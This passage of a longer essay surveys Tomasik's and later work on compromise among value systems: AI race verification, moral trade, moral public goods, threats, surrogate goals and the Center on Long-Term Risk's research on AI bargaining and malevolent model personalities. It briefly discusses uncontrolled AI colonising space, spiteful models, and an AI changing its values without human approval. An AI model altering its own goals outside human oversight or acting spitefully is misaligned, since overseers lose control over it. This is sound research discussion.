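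Tomasik warns against comparing this estimate with ordinary cost-effectiveness figures. He calls his numbers "noisy and arbitrary", and they cover only one of many paths the future might take. If he had divided by 100,000 instead of 10 billion in the last step, the answer would have been 6 billion years.

Most of the factors affect only the size of the estimate, but the last one in the table also determines whether it is positive. Tomasik supposes that efforts to promote cooperation have a 65% chance of increasing it and a 35% chance of reducing it by the same amount, for example because activists upset a stable nuclear balance. If the chance of increasing it were 50%, the estimate would be zero. At 45%, a year of work would cause an expected 20,000 years of suffering. So even if the other numbers are cautious, 60,000 is a lower bound only if one is already confident that the work does more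 good than harm.

### Whether peace would bring more suffering

The 35% covers cases where work for cooperation backfires and causes conflict, but not cases where it succeeds and the resulting peace makes space colonisation more likely. Tomasik acknowledges in *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* that surveillance and stronger governments probably have this effect, because they reduce the risk of catastrophe. With the numbers in his estimate, this effect could easily outweigh the benefit of compromise. If compromise reduces the suffering in a colonised universe by only 1 in 1,000, a 0.1% increase in the chance of colonisation cancels out that reduction.

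Tomasik answers in *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) that the difference between a race and a compromise may be much larger than that. War speeds up weapons development, makes governments accept more risk and makes cooperation harder. He guesses that a future shaped by an AI race could be from 10% to 1,000% worse than a slow and cautious one. If the future shaped by a race contained twice as much suffering, compromise would be worthwhile unless it more than doubled the chance of colonisation. He also thinks most catastrophes are much more likely to cause disorder than extinction, so preventing them would mainly prevent conflict.

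In July 2015 he partly changed his mind. Some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, seemed to him to have a real chance of killing everyone, and he stopped supporting efforts to reduce extinction risks from causes other than AI. He made an exception for AI because an AI that wiped out humanity would probably colonise space itself. But he had already argued that suffering reducers should never support catastrophes, even if they concluded that a catastrophe would reduce suffering in the long run. He reasoned that so many people care about preventing catastrophes that supporting one would be a drastic breach of cooperation.

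Whether this answers the objection depends on how much more likely peace makes space colonisation. Tomasik gives no figure, and Vinding doesn't address the question. The objection is weaker against work on AI. If an uncontrolled AI would colonise space anyway, a deal among AI developers would affect what happens there more than whether colonisation occurs. Tomasik thought working directly on such deals was more promising than trying to prevent catastrophes.

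### Making and keeping a deal over AI

The Emacs and Vi clubs can cooperate because they expect to meet again. In his first essay, Tomasik compares the race to control the first general AI to a prisoner's dilemma that happens only once. If the winner takes everything, the loser has no later round to retaliate in, and d is effectively zero. He hopes that rivals will cooperate in the many smaller steps before that. But a side that expects betrayal at the last step has less reason to keep its earlier promises.

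Tomasik also worries about how each side would check that the other was complying. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), he writes that verification has historically been a weak point of nuclear arms control. He quotes Ted Greenwood, who found in 1986 that no arms agreement had stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and could build. Tomasik's best hope is a world government with a monopoly on military development, though he thinks people should also prepare for a world without one.

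Distance would make checking even harder. If representatives from across our supercluster met at its centre, one round of negotiation would take 110 million years, and nothing would stop a distant galaxy from destroying the inspectors. Tomasik therefore advises the factions to settle before anyone sends out self-replicating probes. They could divide the territory in advance, or agree on one mixture of their values for every probe to carry. With the mixture, no side could cheat by colonising more than its share. Either way, the AI systems would have to keep the same goals for billions of years while learning and changing, which he thinks would be very difficult.

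The race may not be a prisoner's dilemma for every pair of rivals. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a race between states to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They argue that such a race could start a war, produce an AI that nobody controls, or give the people who control the AI enough power to end democracy at home. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too, so verification doesn't need to be close to perfect.

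Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on their assumption that winning alone is worth only 2. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. In Tomasik's story about the ecologists and welfarists, victory is worth 100 and the compromise about 60. Katzke and Futerman are considering states that mainly want to survive. A faction that wants to reshape the universe and is confident that it can control its AI may still prefer to win.

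Researchers also disagree about whether states could verify an agreement. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that rivals would notice. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic. In their chapter of a RAND collection, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), they write that military and civilian AI are so similar and so widespread that an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance would expose military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead form a cartel to keep military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general would probably fail. They hope that the very largest projects stand out, but accept that this could change if developers learn to spread training over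 many sites or need much less computing power.

Detecting a violation doesn't stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes verification, which provides information, from enforcement, which makes cheating less worthwhile, and points out that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. Severe economic sanctions are one possibility. Katzke and Futerman think states would need little enforcement if they understood how dangerous a race was.

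Fearon, whose work on war Tomasik had used in 2013, also contributed to the RAND collection. He argues that AI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could test in advance, and a state that faced a perfect missile defence could smuggle bombs in. The loser of an AI race could therefore still resist conquest if it had well-protected nuclear weapons. Rivals would still have to deal with each other after the race, which would make an agreement easier to keep. Nuclear deterrence helps less with the deals Tomasik wanted, because deterring an invasion may not stop a rival from colonising space, and suffering reducers have no nuclear weapons. Fearon also says he has no considered view on the danger from AI systems that act on their own.

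Even an agreement that both sides want may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. This growth lets a country that secretly breaks the pause advance faster, leaving its rival less time to respond. In the main example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than 6 months two years later. Deterring secret violations therefore takes more and more monitoring, which after 18.9 months costs one of the sides more than the agreement is worth to it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumes. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome in the model, even while cooperation is possible.

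In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for AI labs to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed laws to pace AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. These proposals concern the speed and capability of AI and would not divide the future among value systems.

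## From 2015: how large and how safe the gains are

The first example in Ord's *Moral Trade* is a deal between two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals, and Paul gives 10% of his income to charities that help people in poor countries. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he enjoys many vegetarian dishes and eats meat mainly because it is a bit more convenient. Victoria gives about $100 a year to fight poverty and wouldn't give 1% of her income for that alone. They agree that she will give 1% as long as he eats no meat. Paul's small sacrifice then brings several hundred dollars a year to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

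Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to such deals is trust. Each side needs to know that the other is keeping its promise. Friends can ask each other, and strangers could show receipts or put money in escrow and lose it if they cheat. It is harder to know what the other would have done anyway, which was also a problem for the donation-matching schemes. Paul may not know whether he would have given up meat next year without the deal. Ord suggests that short deals between friends, or with people of known character, suffer least from this.

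Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. And a trade only has to look good to the two people making it, so others may think it makes the world worse. Ord doubts that either problem would make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop offering deals that backfired, and many trades would also please outsiders.

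Vote swapping is a kind of moral trade that has attracted thousands of people. Before the 2000 US presidential election, a supporter of Ralph Nader in a swing state could agree to vote for Al Gore if a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. This gave Gore a vote where it might matter without reducing Nader's share of the national vote. Several websites that matched voters closed because their operators feared prosecution, though a federal appeals court later ruled in favour of such trades.

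### Would people accept a deal?

In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, a draft posted in January 2025, Krzysztof Pelc tested how Americans respond to a trade like the one between Rebecca and Christopher. In the first of two survey experiments, 2,244 people imagined having $100 for a political cause and meeting Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposite cause. Half considered Democratic and Republican causes, and half considered organisations for and against abortion rights. Under the proposed deal, both would instead give to a charity the respondent liked, such as a children's hospital. Of the people considering party causes, 86.2% accepted, compared with 73% of those considering abortion.

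The second experiment made the deal less attractive. It ran from 1 to 4 November 2024, just before the presidential election, and included 2,139 people, all Democrats or Republicans. The money would go to conserving public parks. About 83% still accepted, including 78% of strong partisans and 88% of moderates.

Pelc also described the other person as either a moderate or a strongly committed partisan, and this made almost no difference. Pelc suggests that people wanted to stop a committed opponent from donating but disliked dealing with one, and that these two effects cancelled out. A simpler explanation is that the opponent would have given $100 in either case, so a committed partisan's promise not to donate was worth no more than a moderate's.

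Pelc's model shows why trust matters. Suppose a person gains g for each dollar that goes to their own party, loses g for each dollar to the other party, and gains a for each dollar to the parks. If both people donate to their parties, the donations cancel out and each scores 0. If both keep the deal, each scores 200a. But someone who secretly gives to their party while the other pays for parks scores 100g + 100a. That is more than 200a whenever g is greater than a, so the people who care most about politics have the most reason to cheat.

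Respondents seem to have seen this. Asked for their main concern in the first experiment, 27% in the party version and 23% in the abortion version said they didn't trust Taylor to keep the deal. Only 12% and 14% chose the belief that their own side's organisations were more effective, which was one of Tomasik's guesses about why charities don't cancel opposed donations. The share who felt they would be betraying their beliefs rose from 4% in the party version to 12% in the abortion version.

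Pelc told some people beforehand that members of Congress trade votes, expecting this to make the deal seem normal, but it made them less willing to accept. The effect was stronger among people who judge actions by moral rules and disappeared among those who judge them mainly by results. As with sacred values, how a bargain is presented can matter as well as its terms.

The acceptance rates are high, but nobody had to give up any money, and Pact had drawn little response from real donors. The surveys are better evidence that most people don't find moral trade repugnant than that they would take part. The draft also found no significant effect of a completed trade on people's attitudes to the other party, although Pelc is more hopeful about this in the abstract of another version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*.

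### When more is always better

Even groups willing to compromise may gain little from it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider what trade could achieve once people can settle other galaxies. They expect enormous gains when one view is easy to satisfy. For example, most people might be content with a very good version of ordinary life in the Milky Way, leaving all the other galaxies to a minority who want as much wellbeing as possible. Both groups would get nearly everything they want.

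They are much less hopeful about compromise between two views that are both linear in resources, so that twice as much is always worth twice as much. Neither side will be satisfied with a single galaxy. Having similar values may not help. Two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also think linear values could become more common as people get richer, because people who have met the needs that can be fully satisfied will spend further wealth on whatever they still want more of. If so, the gains Tomasik expected from risk aversion would shrink over time. This is a reason to bargain early, while most people would be happy with comparatively little, but Tomasik was inclined to wait until suffering reducers were stronger.

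A deal between two equal linear sides can also, at most, double what each gets. Suppose each owns half of all resources and would value having everything used its own way at 100. Without a deal, each gets 50, and no deal can give either side more than 100. To come close to that, they would need a "hybrid good" nearly ideal for both. If one side cares about bliss and the other about wisdom, for example, they might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) extends the point to larger groups, where a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal for 100 value systems at once, which probably doesn't exist in most cases.

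Tomasik had already conceded that his linear paperclip and staple factions might gain nothing from a deal. The exceptions he gave also fit within this limit. Trading planets for stars less than doubled what each side got, and the staple with room for paperclips inside was a modest hybrid good.

But the limit of two assumes that the sides are equally strong and don't care what happens in each other's share. A faction with 1% of resources could in principle gain a hundredfold, though its partner could gain only about 1%. Suffering reducers also care a great deal about what others do. If most future suffering would be a by-product that others could avoid with little loss to their own goals, a deal could prevent nearly all of it, even if everyone else's values were linear.

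### Goods that everyone values a little

Forethought proposes a different way for people with linear values to gain: they could all pay for something that each of them values a little, instead of looking for a hybrid good. The paper uses Paul Christiano's term "moral public good" for something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming.

Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which only they value, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of civilisations. If everyone chooses simulations, each person gets a value of 1. If everyone chooses civilisations, each person gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth each, or 1,000 in total, so everyone is a thousand times better off by their own values. With 1,000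 people, the two choices would be equally good, and with fewer, everyone would do better to choose simulations.

The difficulty is that everyone is tempted to free ride. If one person keeps their simulations while everyone else contributes to the shared good, that person gets 999.999 from the others' galaxies and 1 from their own, for a total slightly above the 1,000 they would get by contributing.

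A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would remove the temptation to let others pay, but one person could block it by refusing. If only 90% of people need to sign, each person can hope to be among the 10% who don't pay. Future people might also alter their minds so that they no longer care about the shared good, and nobody would then expect them to contribute. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this, and prefers a government that can tax people for goods they vote for.

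The paper also argues for spreading power widely, because each additional contributor makes the shared good cheaper for everyone else. In a second example there is $100 trillion to spend. People get diminishing value from basic goods such as food and shelter, and linear value from the other two. They value their own simulations 5 billion times as much as the shared good:

| Who controls the money | Basic goods | Own simulations | Shared good |
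|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Forethought found that these conclusions don't hold for every plausible set of values. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good a dollar does. Making the shared good cheaper would not lead them to spend more on it.

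Spreading power can even reduce spending on shared goods. Suppose each person wants exactly one unit of a private good and values a unit of the shared good at 0.005 of that private unit. One person with 1,000 units would keep one and spend 999 on the shared good. If 100 people had 10 units each and acted together, spending one unit each on the shared good would bring every person the equivalent of 0.5 private units. That is less than the one private unit they want, so they would each keep one unit and spend 900 in total on the shared good. Spreading power often has the same effect when people can't coordinate at all, because more people have private wants to satisfy first.

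For suffering reducers, the most important question is what the shared good turns out to be. Many people dislike suffering at least a little, so preventing it could attract very broad support. But Forethought also mentions that people might unite to punish wrongdoers excessively or to keep large regions of space as nature preserves. Forethought counts the preserves as having no value, while Tomasik would count them as harmful if they contained suffering wild animals.

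The paper offers one possible way round free riding that needs no government: the cooperation between distant agents that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2017 and Treutlein later modelled. If I contribute to the shared good, that is evidence that many others who reason like me are contributing too, and if I free ride, they probably will as well. Even a dictator with no rivals on Earth would then have a reason to contribute. This depends on a disputed view in decision theory, that an action can be worth taking because of what it indicates about others' choices as well as what it causes. It also depends on how many agents reason like us and share our moral aims but not our private ones, and Forethought's authors disagree about how large the resulting gains would be.

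### Threats

Bargaining can also leave one side worse off than if the other had never existed. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources for something he thinks worthless. Suppose that without Alice, Bob could use his resources to prevent 10 units of suffering. Alice demands half of his resources and will otherwise cause 8 units of suffering. If he gives in, he prevents 5 units. If he refuses, he prevents 10 but she causes 8, for a net reduction of only 2.

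Bob and Alice are both better off if Bob pays, so paying is a Pareto improvement on the disagreement point, but only because Alice's threat made that point so bad. If Bob had a policy of never giving in and Alice believed it, she would have no reason to threaten him. If she didn't believe it, she might still commit to the threat and carry it out.

For suffering reducers, even a few executed threats could outweigh the benefits of compromise, because deliberate effort can probably cause far more suffering than ordinary activities do as a by-product. Suppose ordinary activities cause as much suffering as someone could cause deliberately with 0.1% of all resources, and compromise halves this. If bargaining also leads people to spend more than 0.05% of resources on carrying out threats, total suffering goes up. Someone who mainly wants to create happy lives would lose very little if 0.05% of resources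 went to threats, and could still consider the bargaining a great success.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with better values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. They aren't sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would last. They say they haven't studied the problem closely, and that others publish little about it because discussing threats may make them more likely.

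Forethought sees a similar danger in moral public goods. Once a group can act together, others may find it easier to threaten the whole group with something all its members dislike. Forethought expects that most members would still gain overall, but that people mainly concerned with preventing bad outcomes might not, because they face the threats and get less of the benefit.

### Surrogate goals

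In 2018, Tobias Baumann proposed a remedy he called surrogate goals. Suppose a suffering reducer builds an AI to act on their behalf, and makes it care slightly more about preventing something harmless, such as the production of metal cubes of a certain size, than about preventing suffering. Someone who wants to extort resources from the AI now does best to threaten to make cubes. The AI gives up as much as it would have before, but if it refuses and the other side carries out the threat, they make harmless cubes instead of causing suffering.

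In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni treats surrogate goals as one kind of "safe Pareto improvement", a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. In another version, which resembles Powell's lottery for an indivisible prize, the parties agree to simulate a war if negotiations fail and to accept the result instead of fighting. They can agree on this less destructive way to handle failure without agreeing on what would be fair.

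The other side may still refuse to accept the surrogate goal unless it can be sure that the AI won't make higher demands. An AI that no longer fears real harm might do so, much as insured people take more risks. DiGiovanni describes conditions under which each party would want to take part, but some of them require each AI to check how the other would have behaved in different circumstances. It may be enough to verify that an AI has a surrogate goal and that its owner has handed all the bargaining over to it, but this is an open question.

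Surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before making any other commitments about bargaining. Otherwise the demands come from an agent that has nothing to lose from threats against the surrogate goal. The parties may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements, and would then have to bargain over which one to use.

Developers could accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. A company might sensibly forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all the humans, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because no one would be left to approve it. DiGiovanni suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone.

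### From compromise to bargaining failure

The Center on Long-Term Risk began in July 2013, the same month as Tomasik's essay, and volunteers did all its work that year, according to the center's *Transparency*. It later became a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, and moved to an independent UK charity at the end of 2021. Its 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, turned to how AI systems might deal with each other. *Research*, the center's overview of its work, describes that agenda as a continuing influence, especially on safe Pareto improvements.

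AI systems could make bargaining easier or much more dangerous. If they can make binding promises, each could agree to cooperate on condition that the other does. But two AIs could also each commit a successor to demanding 60% of the same resource before either learns what the other has done. This differs from Fearon's commitment problem, in which states cannot bind themselves, because here both sides bind themselves too soon.

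Taylor and Cook (2025) wrote in *2025 Plans* that the group's main priority for that year was experiments with language models. They hoped to build expertise and closer relations with AI companies, and were choosing between three subjects: the personalities that models develop, how models behave in long interactions with each other, and how AI could help with research on strategy. They also planned to study when attempts to reduce the risk of extreme suffering would reliably help and when they might backfire.

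Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes the two main agendas the group had chosen by the end of the year. One was about how language models acquire malicious personalities. This also matters for bargaining, because a spiteful system might want to hurt its opponent even when a deal would serve it better. The researchers had begun to test whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful in other situations. The other agenda was safe Pareto improvements, on which the group was drafting proposals for AI companies.

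In the first half of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk narrowed the first agenda to malevolent personalities and published the plan for the second, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). It had begun testing whether current models make commitments that would unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. A shortage of researchers was holding back this work, so the group planned a four-week online course for August to train more people and find potential hires.
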